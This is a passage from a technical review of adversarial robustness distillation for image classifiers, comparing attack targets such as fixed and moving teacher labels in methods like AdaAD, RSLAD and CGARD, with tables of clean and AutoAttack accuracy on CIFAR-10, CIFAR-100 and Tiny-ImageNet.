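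The formula also suggests that a loss that aligns the two models' input gradients should help AdaAD. Lee and colleagues' method, IGDM, adds such a loss. Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18 students with 15 teachers. Adding IGDM to AdaAD raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.06 to 1.25 points with 14 of the teachers and made no difference with the other one.

### The cost of teacher gradients

AdaAD needs a forward and a backward pass through the teacher at each of the ten attack steps. It can't reuse the teacher's predictions in later epochs because the perturbed images depend on the student's current weights.

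If a pass through the teacher takes $k$ times as much arithmetic as a pass through the student, each attack step takes about $1+k$ times as much arithmetic as a step with a fixed target. For the MobileNetV2 student and WideResNet teacher that Goldblum and colleagues used, $k$ is about 70. The difference in training time is usually smaller, because GPUs run large networks more efficiently than small ones. Huang and colleagues report no training times.

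Lee and Chung's faster search replaces the teacher with a linear approximation. It computes the teacher's logits on the clean image and the gradient of only the true-class logit. At each attack step, it multiplies this gradient by the current perturbation, scales the result, and adds it to the true-class logit, leaving the other logits unchanged. The attack therefore uses the true label again, but only to select the logit.

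### Why the input need not be misclassified

An attack on the true label searches for an image that the student misclassifies. AdaAD instead searches for an image on which the student's and teacher's predicted probabilities differ most. These can differ even when both models classify the image correctly. They can also be similar on an image that the student misclassifies, if the teacher comes close to misclassifying it too.

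Suppose there are two classes, a teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.90 on the clean picture, and the search can reach two perturbed pictures, A and B. The numbers are again illustrative.

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability of the right class | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Teacher's probability of the right class | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Loss with the true label | 0.92 | 0.01 |
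| KL from the teacher's clean prediction | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| KL from the teacher's prediction on the same picture | 0.05 | 0.43 |

Searches with the true label and with the fixed teacher target both choose picture A, which the student gets wrong. A search with the moving target chooses B, which both models classify correctly. Training on B lowers the student's confidence from 0.99 towards 0.80 and does not directly correct its error at A. Even if the search had chosen A, the update would have raised the student's probability there only towards 0.55, while RSLAD's would have raised it towards 0.90.

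A fixed target can also lead to a picture that the student gets right, but in the earlier two-class example, the student had to become more confident than the fixed label. With a moving target, the loss can be large even if the student's prediction stays at 0.90, because the teacher's prediction may change enough on its own.

With a fixed target, even a teacher that is easy to fool could in principle produce a robust student. But a student that matched the teacher's predictions on every input, including perturbed ones, would be exactly as robust as the teacher and fail under the same attacks. AdaAD therefore depends more on the teacher being robust.

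### Training with a larger budget

Because the search doesn't have to produce misclassified pictures, Huang and colleagues expected AdaAD to tolerate a larger budget during training. They trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and tested them all with AutoAttack at the usual 8/255.

With a WideResNet-34-10 teacher, which scores 51.79% under AutoAttack, the AdaAD student's accuracy under the same attack rose from 50.06% at the smallest training budget to 52.86% at the largest, and its clean accuracy hardly changed. With a more robust WideResNet-34-20 teacher, which scores 57.71%, the student's accuracy rose from 51.37% to 54.23%. At the largest budget, the six methods compared with AdaAD, including standard adversarial training, TRADES, ARD and RSLAD, fell below 60% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy with either teacher.

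The collapse happens because the label is fixed. A change of 32/255 is an eighth of the full range of a pixel value, and a small network can't give the same answer across such a large region without losing much of its ability to tell classes apart. AdaAD trains the student to give a constant answer only where the teacher's answer is constant.

The search may not have been able to use all of the largest budget. Huang and colleagues' default attack takes ten steps of 2/255, and they mention no other setting for this test. Ten such steps can change a pixel value by only about 20/255, so the search could not have gone further unless the step size also increased.

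A larger budget also suits AdaAD and not the other methods, so the fairest comparison takes each method at its best setting, and AdaAD still leads. In the experiments with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher, the best of the other methods at 8/255 is TRADES, which uses no teacher and reaches 49.21%. RSLAD reaches only 48.45%, but Zi and colleagues, who used a different teacher and trained for 300 epochs instead of 200, found it about 2 points more robust than TRADES. Huang and colleagues' comparison may therefore understate how robust RSLAD can be.

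The student scores 52.86% and its teacher 51.79%, which is odd because a perfect copy of the teacher would minimize the loss. The gain of about one point must come from differences between the two networks. Perhaps the student fails to reproduce some of the sharp changes in the teacher's predictions that an attacker could exploit, but Huang and colleagues don't test this.

### AdaAD against RSLAD

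At equal budgets, AdaAD's advantage over RSLAD is less reliable in robustness than in clean accuracy. The table shows results from three groups, all with a training budget of 8/255. Li and colleagues trained both methods as baselines for CGARD. Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures are for the WideResNet-34-10 teacher.

| Source | Dataset and student | Clean, RSLAD | Clean, AdaAD | AutoAttack, RSLAD | AutoAttack, AdaAD |
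|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.60% | 86.75% | 48.45% | 50.06% |
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 83.24% | 86.80% | 47.18% | 47.97% |
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.55% | 62.19% | 27.77% | 26.74% |
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 56.04% | 61.44% | 24.56% | 25.91% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.98% | 84.28% | 51.49% | 52.02% |
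| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 83.11% | 83.86% | 50.28% | 49.95% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.55% | 58.91% | 28.00% | 27.80% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 56.78% | 57.95% | 26.94% | 25.55% |
| Lee and Chung | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.68% | 58.57% | 22.66% | 23.15% |
| Lee and Chung | Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 53.18% | 57.26% | 21.42% | 22.11% |

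AdaAD has higher clean accuracy than RSLAD in all ten comparisons but higher robust accuracy in only six. In Huang and colleagues' own results, it is 1.03 points behind RSLAD under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Li and colleagues found it behind in three of their four settings, including both with a MobileNetV2. For a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues found AdaAD 1.35 points ahead, while Li and colleagues found it 1.39 points behind. The two groups used different teachers and lengths of training, and Huang and colleagues removed RSLAD's clean term, so the disagreement could have several causes.

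The poor results on CIFAR-100 may arise because even robust teachers misclassify most attacked pictures there. Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 teacher correctly classifies 64.07% of clean test pictures but only 30.57% under AutoAttack, so its prediction on a perturbed picture is a less reliable label than its prediction on the clean one. This can't be the whole explanation, because AdaAD had the advantage with the same teacher and a MobileNetV2 student.

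For ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, the evidence favours AdaAD more clearly. In Lee and Chung's experiments, it was more robust than RSLAD with all 15 teachers, by 0.11 to 3.62 points (1.5 on average). The two largest leads came with the two smallest teachers, which are about the size of the student, possibly because a student imitates a teacher of its own size more easily. But AdaAD led by only 0.55 points when Huang and colleagues distilled a ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18.

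Averaging the student's weights over the later part of training can remove AdaAD's lead over RSLAD. Lee and Chung tested this with a WideResNet-28-10 teacher whose predictions are very confident. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 40.57% to 46.60% for RSLAD and from 43.27% to 46.19% for AdaAD. With this teacher, most of AdaAD's original advantage probably came from reducing robust overfitting, which weight averaging also does.

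### Changing only the attack target

AdaAD and RSLAD differ in both their attacks and their weight updates, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the attack target. *MMARD* comes closer by putting the moving target into the attacks of ARD, RSLAD and Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD) while keeping their weight updates. IAD normally attacks the true label and trains the student on a mixture of the teacher's predictions and the student's own.

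*MMARD* argues that a robust teacher's prediction on a clean picture lies far from the teacher's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, so attacks that use this prediction miss information about where the boundary lies. A moving target is meant to bring the training pictures closer to the boundary. The loss doesn't guarantee this, because the student and the teacher can also disagree most where the teacher is very confident and the student isn't. *MMARD* illustrates the idea with diagrams but doesn't measure how close the pictures get to the boundary.

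For ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, *MMARD* reports gains in AutoAttack accuracy of 0.59 points for ARD, 0.36 for IAD and 0.22 for RSLAD. The corresponding gains in clean accuracy are 1.86, 2.21 and 1.00 points. But the new networks trained for 300 epochs, while the ARD and IAD baselines are identical to the figures Zi and colleagues published for 200-epoch runs. The table instead uses the 300-epoch results that Zi and colleagues also published for both methods.

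| Weight update | Clean, original attack | Clean, moving target | AutoAttack, original attack | AutoAttack, moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 84.40% | 85.79% | 49.70% | 49.78% |
| IAD | 83.68% | 85.45% | 49.54% | 49.46% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 84.38% | 51.49% | 51.71% |

The gains in robust accuracy fall to 0.08 points for ARD and −0.08 for IAD, while RSLAD's stays at 0.22. All three are within the run-to-run variation of about 0.23 points that Gowal and colleagues found. The gains in clean accuracy, 1.39, 1.77 and 1.00 points, are more convincing, though the two papers also use different learning-rate schedules. On this evidence, a moving target in the attack raises clean accuracy and barely changes robustness.

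An experiment by Zi and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained two ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with the same update, which matches the student's prediction to the teacher's on each clean image and on its attacked version. The student trained with the fixed teacher target in the attack had 82.95% clean accuracy and 51.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 79.04% and 49.83% for the student trained with the moving target.

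These figures are hard to reconcile with *MMARD*, which reports 84.06% clean accuracy and 52.05% under AutoAttack for a student trained with the moving target in both the attack and the update. Both experiments use the same student architecture, teacher and number of epochs. Zi and colleagues' update also has a term for the clean image, but that term should raise clean accuracy, not lower it by 5 points.

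A difference in the gradient might explain the gap. A program can recompute the teacher's prediction at every step but still treat it as a constant when computing the gradient. The search then follows only $J_S^{\top}(p-q)$, without the teacher term, so it may move a pixel in the wrong direction, like the "deer" pixel above, and even reduce the disagreement. Zi and colleagues don't say whether their gradients passed through the teacher. The algorithm in *MMARD*, as written, differentiates the whole loss.

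The complete *MMARD* method also changes the update, which uses the true label even though the attack does not. It measures the angle between two directions, from the true label to a model's prediction on the clean picture and from the true label to its prediction on the attacked picture, and trains the student to match the teacher's angle. This raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.05% to 52.50%.

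### Separate inputs for the student and the teacher

In AdaAD, one perturbed picture has to serve both models, so a pixel change that moves the student in a useful direction may move the teacher the same way and cancel the effect. CGARD, which Li and colleagues introduced in October 2026, avoids this by searching for two pictures within the same budget, $x_S$ for the student and $x_T$ for the teacher:

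$$\max_{x_S,\,x_T}\ \tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x_S)\,\|\,T(x_T)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x_T)\,\|\,S(x_S)\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CE}\big(y,T(x_T)\big)\le \mathrm{CE}\big(y,T(x)\big).$$

The true label appears only in the constraint, which requires the teacher to be at least as confident in the true class on its own picture as on the clean one. The search takes ten steps.

1. Start both pictures from the clean one, with separate random changes of about 0.001.
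2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each picture. The student's picture receives only the gradient through the student, and the teacher's picture only the gradient through the teacher.
3. Move each picture by 2/255 in the direction of the signs, and project it back into the budget.
4. If the teacher's picture violates the constraint, reset it to the clean picture. Then return to the second step.

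In the earlier example, the "deer" pixel can now move down in the student's picture and up in the teacher's. If the student is more confident in the true class than the teacher, AdaAD can increase their disagreement by making the teacher less confident. CGARD's constraint prevents this, so the teacher's picture goes back to the clean one and the attack uses the fixed teacher target for that step. If the student is losing confidence, the teacher's picture can move in the opposite direction, which makes the target more confident in the true class and the attack more like an attack on the true label.

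The update trains the student's prediction on $x_S$ to match the teacher's predictions on $x_T$ (weight 0.3) and $x_S$ (weight 0.7).

Li and colleagues compared this joint search with a sequential one, which finds the teacher's picture, fixes the teacher's prediction on it, and then attacks the student. The sequential search therefore attacks a fixed target, though a different one from RSLAD's. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it gave 84.25% clean accuracy and 51.01% under AutoAttack, while the joint search gave 82.96% and 52.46%. The joint search, whose target moves, was thus 1.45 points better on robustness and 1.29 points worse on clean accuracy, the reverse of the pattern in *MMARD*. But the sequential search also uses ordinary KL divergence instead of the symmetric version, so the moving target may not explain the whole difference.

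In each of four settings, CGARD was 0.44 to 0.72 points more robust than the best method Li and colleagues compared it with. Its lead over AdaAD doesn't seem to come from its attack. When the update used only the teacher's prediction on $x_S$, as AdaAD's does, the ResNet-18 student scored 51.83% on CIFAR-10, slightly below AdaAD's 52.02%. It reached 52.46% only when the update combined both labels.

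### Matching the teacher along the path of the attack

AdaAD matches the teacher at a single point within the budget, although its original aim was to match it everywhere. PGD passes through a series of other points on its way, and AdaAD discards them. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples*, keep them for training. If the attack takes $n$ steps and $x^{(i)}$ is the picture after step $i$, their update includes the term

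$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x^{(i)})\,\|\,S(x^{(i)})\big).$$

The weight $w_i$ is larger for later steps, and for pictures where the student's probability for the true class is far from the teacher's probability on the clean picture. The teacher's label therefore affects the update through $w_i$, but the attack uses the true label and needs no teacher gradients.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, matching the teacher only on the clean image and the final attacked image gave 50.66% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the attack's intermediate images raised this to 51.70% and lowered clean accuracy from 83.09% to 82.74%. On CIFAR-100, adding them raised robust accuracy from 25.32% to 26.95%. These gains are as large as many that other papers report for a new attack target, and they come entirely from changing the training update.

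The full method, DARWIN, also attacks images of other classes to make them resemble the current class, and trains the student to keep the two groups apart. It reaches 84.48% clean accuracy and 52.24% under AutoAttack. When Dong and colleagues replaced the true labels in its attacks with the teacher's predictions on clean images, it scored 84.35% and 52.33%. The choice between these two attack targets made almost no difference, with so much of the training signal coming from the update.

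*CARD* (2026) uses the search for disagreement to change the teacher instead of the student. It freezes a trained student and looks for the perturbed picture on which the teacher's prediction is furthest from the student's prediction on the clean picture. It then updates the teacher's weights to bring the two predictions closer.

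## Does clean accuracy rise only because the attack is weaker?

In all ten comparisons above, AdaAD gave higher clean accuracy than RSLAD. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the label, arguing that a constant label is slightly wrong for most perturbed pictures and that a teacher's prediction for each one is closer to right. Another possible explanation is that a soft target produces a weaker attack, and clean accuracy tends to rise when the attack is weaker.

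### Local invariance

The argument about constant labels comes from Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. It assumes that every picture has right class probabilities, written $P(x)$ here, which are the proportions of each label among all pictures that look exactly like $x$. These change with the picture, since blurring a cat slightly makes it slightly less clearly a cat. But standard adversarial training uses one label for the whole perturbation budget, so in effect it minimises

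$$R_{\text{const}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

For any one image, this loss is zero only if the student predicts exactly $P(x)$ for every perturbation within the budget. Pang and colleagues call this pressure towards a constant prediction local invariance, and they think it is one of the main reasons robustness lowers clean accuracy.

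For example, suppose two equally common pictures lie within each other's perturbation budget, and the correct probability of "cat" is 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. A student that predicts exactly 0.9 and 0.7 has an average worst-case loss of 0.135, because the attack can turn each picture into the other, where the student's prediction doesn't match the original picture's probability. Predicting 0.8 for both reduces this loss to 0.032, the lowest possible, and is also best if the dataset supplies hard labels in these proportions.

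Training on the constant-label loss therefore moves the student away from the right probabilities, even with unlimited data. Pang and colleagues confirmed this on a one-dimensional problem where they knew $P$. They trained a small network on 60,000 examples, and its predictions still converged to a curve that was too smooth.

To fix this, Pang and colleagues replace $P(x)$ with $P(x+\delta)$ in the formula and call the result the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. It is zero when the student predicts the right probabilities everywhere. AdaAD's loss is the same formula with a robust teacher in place of $P$. Pang and colleagues could not minimise SCORE directly, because PGD would need the gradient of $P$ with respect to the pixels and their estimates of it were too noisy. AdaAD gets a usable gradient from the teacher, but the teacher is a good substitute for $P$ only if its predictions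 resemble $P$ on perturbed pictures as well as clean ones.

Pang and colleagues also show how far the constant-label loss can go before it does harm. If a true distance $D$ replaces KL divergence in both losses, then

$$|R_{\text{const}}-C|\;\le\;R_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;R_{\text{const}}+C,\qquad C=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}}D\big(P(x),P(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The constant $C$ measures how much the correct probabilities vary within the perturbation budget. While $R_{\text{const}}$ is large, lowering it also lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once $R_{\text{const}}$ falls below $C$, lowering it further forces SCORE up. In the one-dimensional problem, $C$ was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when $R_{\text{const}}$ reached about that value. Pang and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of robust overfitting, but they don't consider the explanation conclusive.

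### Label noise in adversarial training

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) treats this mismatch as label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training set. Suppose a clean picture is certainly a cat, but after the attack the correct probability of "cat" is 0.9. If people labelled many such attacked pictures, about 10% of the labels would not be "cat". Adversarial training labels all of them "cat", so about 10% of its labels are noise, although no single picture looks mislabelled.

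Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the share of wrong labels, $p_e$. With probability at least $1-\nu$,

$$p_e\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M-\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\nu)}{2N}} .$$

Here $q$ is the average right probability of the assigned class on clean pictures, and $N$ is the number of pictures. $L$ limits how fast the right probability can change, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are its smallest and largest curvature. For small budgets, the theorem's limit rises with the budget and with the share of ambiguous pictures. If every clean picture is unambiguous, $q$ is 1 and the theorem does not guarantee any noise. The theorem also requires $\sigma_m$ to be above zero, meaning that the right probability curves in every direction, which is a strong assumption for pictures with 3,072 values.

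The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Dong, Liu and Shang used a robust network to attack 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then ran ordinary training on the resulting fixed images. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the new network overfitted badly. Random noise caused no overfitting even at 80/255, so large perturbations alone do not explain the overfitting.

They then changed the label in the weight update but kept the true label in the attack. The new label mixes the true label with a previously trained robust network's prediction on the attacked image. They chose the proportions and the temperature using a validation set, and on CIFAR-10 the robust network's prediction gets a weight of 0.8. For a ResNet-18 at its best checkpoint, clean accuracy rose from 82.67% to 84.26% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.35% to 49.05%. Robust accuracy had dropped by 0.25 points by the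 end of training, instead of 5.93. On CIFAR-100 both accuracies rose by about 1.5 points, while on Tiny-ImageNet robust accuracy rose by 1.09 points and clean accuracy fell by 0.26.

A better label can therefore raise both accuracies without any change to the attack target. This supports the argument about constant labels, but it is evidence about the label used in the update, so the attack target could still matter for other reasons.

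### Objections to the argument

At a budget of 8/255, a person usually gives the attacked picture the same label as the clean one. Pang and colleagues go further and assume that the right class never changes within the budget. They object that training requires all the probabilities to stay the same, which is much stronger than the sensible requirement that the most probable class stay the same.

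That reply is incomplete, because flattening directly lowers accuracy only where the right class changes. In the example with two pictures, the flat student gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 on both, so it still classifies both correctly even though its probabilities are wrong. If the right probabilities of "cat" were 0.6 and 0.3, a flat student would give both pictures 0.45 and get the first one wrong. Where the class doesn't change, any loss of accuracy has to be indirect, for example because a small network uses up its capacity on being flat.

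Perturbations do sometimes change a picture's correct class. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* attributes people's error rate of about 10% on attacked pictures to perturbations that made the original label a poor fit. In one example, people no longer agreed that a picture of a horse showed a horse. The study attacked a very robust network, and such attacks are more likely to fool people than attacks on ordinary networks. So the direct harm is probably real but limited to a minority of pictures.

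Another objection is that the teacher's own adversarial training used constant labels, so if constant labels flatten predictions, the teacher's predictions are too flat as well. In the example, the teacher would predict 0.8 for both pictures, and the student would learn the same error. Huang and colleagues reply that a teacher's predictions do vary within the budget. This is true of their WideResNet-34-10 teacher, which classifies 87.20% of clean test pictures correctly but only 51.79% under AutoAttack, so an attack can change its correct answer on about 35 of every 100 pictures. But if the right class changes on only about 10 of every 100, most of the changes in the teacher's answers are errors.

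Dong, Liu and Shang do prove that a robust network's predictions approximate the right probabilities. Their limit on the error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa MK}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\nu}}+\Big(\big(\tfrac32-\tfrac1K\big)L_\theta+L\Big)\rho\varepsilon ,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\kappa$ and $\rho$ are constants of at least 1, and $L_\theta$ limits how fast the network's prediction changes. $M$ is the number of neighbourhoods of radius $\rho\varepsilon$ that it takes to cover all the training pictures. Two different photographs rarely agree to within 8/255 at every pixel value, so with $\rho=1$ almost every CIFAR-10 picture needs its own neighbourhood, and $M$ is close to $N$. The first term is then at least about 1.86, but the error, measured as total variation distance, can never exceed 1. Larger neighbourhoods shrink the first term and increase the second. For real pictures, then, the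 case for the teacher's labels rests on experiments.

### Friendly adversarial training

The best evidence that clean accuracy rises only because the attack is weaker comes from friendly adversarial training, which uses no teacher or soft labels. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes this method, which weakens the attack on purpose. PGD runs against the true label as usual, but it stops soon after the student first misclassifies the image. A setting $\tau$ fixes how many more steps it takes. If the student first fails after step 3 and $\tau$ is 1, the attack stops after step 4 instead of step 10. If the student never fails, the attack runs to the end.

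The reasoning is that a full attack often goes further than necessary, pushing some pictures so far across the class boundary that their representations inside the network end up among those of clean pictures from another class. It is hard to fit both groups at once, so clean accuracy falls.

In tests with five runs per setting, clean accuracy fell steadily as $\tau$ rose. Robust accuracy rose at first but levelled off after about $\tau=2$, so the later steps of the attack lowered clean accuracy while adding almost no robustness. Stopping the attack early in TRADES with a WideResNet-34-10 raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 86.60%. Accuracy fell from 56.61% to 55.98% under 20-step PGD, and from 54.47% to 54.29% under the C&W attack, which maximises a margin. The figures for TRADES without the early stop come from its original paper, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack for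 these comparisons, so they could have missed small losses of robustness.

Many soft-target papers report that clean accuracy rises by one or two points with little change in robustness. This result can't show that the soft label caused the gain, because stopping PGD early can alone produce the same result.

But unlike a soft-target attack, friendly training stops only once the student is wrong, so it keeps the adversarial examples and removes the excess perturbation. An attack on the student's own prediction can miss the adversarial example altogether, and that kind of weakness should reduce robustness more.

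Friendly training also tolerates large perturbation budgets during training, a property that Huang and colleagues present as an advantage of AdaAD. Standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 broke down above about 15/255. Friendly training still worked above that level when tested with PGD, but it did poorly against the C&W attack above about 19/255. AdaAD's gains at 32/255 were measured under AutoAttack, so weakening the attack alone doesn't seem to reproduce them.

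### Comparing methods at equal clean accuracy

Every adversarial training method has some setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness, such as the perturbation budget used in training or the weight $\beta$ in TRADES. Changing this setting moves the method along a curve of clean accuracy against robust accuracy. From one pair of clean and robust accuracies, we can't tell whether a new attack target has shifted the whole curve or only moved the method to another point on the same curve.

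Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with a version of TRADES that uses squared error instead of KL divergence, adding a million generated images to the training data. Lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% and barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack, which went from 60.78% to 60.89%. At $\beta=2$, clean accuracy was 89.28% and AutoAttack accuracy was 60.13%. A comparison of a new method with only the usual $\beta=6$ could therefore show a two-point gain in clean accuracy that lowering $\beta$ would also have given.

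Methods can be compared fairly at equal clean accuracy, or by training each with a range of perturbation budgets and comparing the curves. Gowal and colleagues did this on a small scale by increasing the training budget of standard adversarial training by 10% and 20%, while still testing every network at 8/255.

| Method and training budget | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
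|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Standard, 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| Standard, 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |

At equal perturbation budgets, TRADES is 1.11 points more robust than standard adversarial training. Raising the budget for standard training to 9.6/255 narrows the gap to 0.10 points, with clean accuracy 0.86 points higher than that of TRADES. Nearly all of the apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came from its position on the trade-off curve between clean accuracy and robustness. With extra data, TRADES is still 0.68 points more robust, but its clean accuracy is 1.03 points lower. Gowal and colleagues add that larger budgets did not help TRADES in the same way.

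In the same figures, reducing the standard attack's budget from 9.6/255 to 8/255 lowers robustness by about 0.8 points for each point of clean accuracy gained, or about 0.2 with extra data. Replacing the true label with the student's own prediction in the standard attack lowers it by about 0.7 points per point gained, or 1.6 with extra data. The new target therefore does about as well as a smaller budget without extra data, but much worse with it. These rates are only approximate because clean accuracy varies so much between runs, but they don't suggest that the new target improves the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

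### Experiments that changed only the attack

The table shows how accuracy changed when experiments described in earlier sections replaced the attack target but kept the weight update. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack or, for Gowal and colleagues, a similarly strong set of attacks.

| Source | Weight update | Change of attack target | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | Standard | True label to own prediction | +3.36 | −2.27 |
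| Gowal and colleagues, extra data | Standard | True label to own prediction | +0.93 | −1.52 |
| Gowal and colleagues | TRADES | True label to own prediction | −0.27 | −0.85 |
| Gowal and colleagues, extra data | TRADES | True label to own prediction | −0.76 | +0.47 |
| Zi and colleagues | ARD | True label to fixed teacher | +0.30 | +0.65 |
| Zi and colleagues | RSLAD | True label to fixed teacher | −1.06 | +1.55 |
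| Zi and colleagues | Teacher's label on each picture | Fixed to moving teacher | −3.91 | −1.43 |
| Dong, Koniusz and colleagues | DARWIN | True label to fixed teacher | −0.13 | +0.09 |

If a soft target only weakened the attack, clean accuracy should rise and robust accuracy should fall or stay level. Only the two rows for own-prediction attacks with the standard update clearly fit this pattern. With RSLAD's update, the fixed teacher target lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, as a stronger attack would. With ARD's update, it slightly raises both.

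Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, found a similar reversal when they mixed true labels into RSLAD. Putting more weight on the true labels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness, and the best compromise was near equal weights. Their experiment concerns RSLAD's labels in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the attack.

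The explanation that the attack is simply weaker fits the results better if "weaker" means weaker against the loss that the update lowers. An attack on KL divergence from the student's own prediction is a poor way to maximise the cross-entropy in the standard update, but it maximises exactly the KL term in the TRADES update. In six rows of the table (the four from Gowal and colleagues and the last two from Zi and colleagues), only one of the two attacks maximises the same loss that the update lowers on attacked pictures. That attack gives lower clean accuracy in all six rows and higher robust accuracy in four. *MMARD* reports a seventh case in which RSLAD gained 1.00 point of clean accuracy when its attack no longer matched its update, though the two networks had different learning-rate schedules. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from looking at the results afterwards, and nobody seems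 to have tested it directly.

This version of the explanation might also account for part of the clean accuracy gain that Dong, Liu and Shang found, because their attack on the true label no longer maximises the loss with the new label. It doesn't explain why robust accuracy also rose by 1.70 points. It also doesn't explain the small gain in both accuracies with ARD's update, if that gain is real.

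Whether the difference is real depends on how much results vary from run to run, and repeated runs are scarce. For standard training, Gowal and colleagues measured a spread of 0.23 points in robust accuracy and 1.20 in clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues averaged five runs of ResNet-18 for each of six training settings, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.35 points under AutoAttack and 0.05 to 0.41 on clean images. Those runs compare loss functions that change both the attack and the update, so they don't isolate the effect of changing the attack's targets.

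If 0.23 is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33. The robust gain of 0.65 points with ARD's update is borderline, at twice that. The 3.36-point rise in clean accuracy in the first row is also only about twice the standard deviation of a difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in robust accuracy, a study would need about four runs of each attack. For a one-point difference in clean accuracy, it would need about three runs at the largest spread Pang and colleagues found, but about 23 at the spread Gowal and colleagues found without extra data.

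## Teachers that are wrong or too confident

If a teacher gives most of its probability to a wrong class, an attack based on its soft labels can push the student towards the right answer. Strong teachers rarely misclassify training images, but some give almost all their probability to one class on nearly every image, and their students can end up less robust than a student trained without a teacher.

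### An attack on a wrong label

Suppose a picture shows a cat. The student classifies it correctly, giving cat, dog and deer probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so it mistakes the cat for a dog. The table shows the weights $p-q$ for this student with four attack targets.

| Attack target | $q$ | Weights $p-q$ |
|---|---|---|
| True label | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
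| Teacher's label | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.3, 0) |
| Teacher's label with cat and dog swapped | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.2, 0) |
| Half true label, half teacher's label | (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) | (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) |

The attack on the teacher's label raises "cat" and lowers "dog", the reverse of what the true-label attack does. If it brings the student's prediction to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the KL divergence from the teacher rises from 0.21 to 1.08, which counts as success because the search maximizes this divergence. A perturbed picture on which the student predicts (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) would be a real adversarial example, but its loss is zero, the lowest possible. The search therefore moves away from pictures on which the student repeats the teacher's mistake.

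In the earlier two-class example, the teacher was right, and this happened only when the student was overconfident. A wrong teacher gives the true class a probability below 0.5, so it happens whenever the student gives that class 0.5 or more.

RSLAD's update then moves the student's prediction on the new picture towards (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), so the student learns to classify an even clearer cat as a dog. Keeping the true label in the attack, as ARD does, fixes the attack but not the update. The attack may well find a picture on which the student predicts (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), but the update does not correct this error because the student already matches the teacher there.

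With AdaAD's moving target, the gradient also passes through the teacher. At the clean picture, the teacher's weights are about (−0.23, 0.25, −0.02), which push it further towards "dog". So the search can increase the disagreement by moving the student towards the right answer and the teacher further away from it.

Such errors are rare with strong teachers on CIFAR-10. Lee and Chung perturbed the training images to fool a student, and two strong public teachers still classified 98.73% and 99.39% of them correctly. The teachers had been trained on the same images, which probably explains much of their accuracy. Weaker teachers make more mistakes, and several methods aim to reduce the harm these cause.

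### Partial trust and corrected labels

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, found that a teacher's accuracy on the student's attacked pictures falls during training. The student becomes more robust, so the attacks on it become harder, and the teacher has never seen them. Their method, IAD, therefore mixes the teacher's label with the student's own prediction on the clean picture. Zi and colleagues give its loss in a form equivalent to

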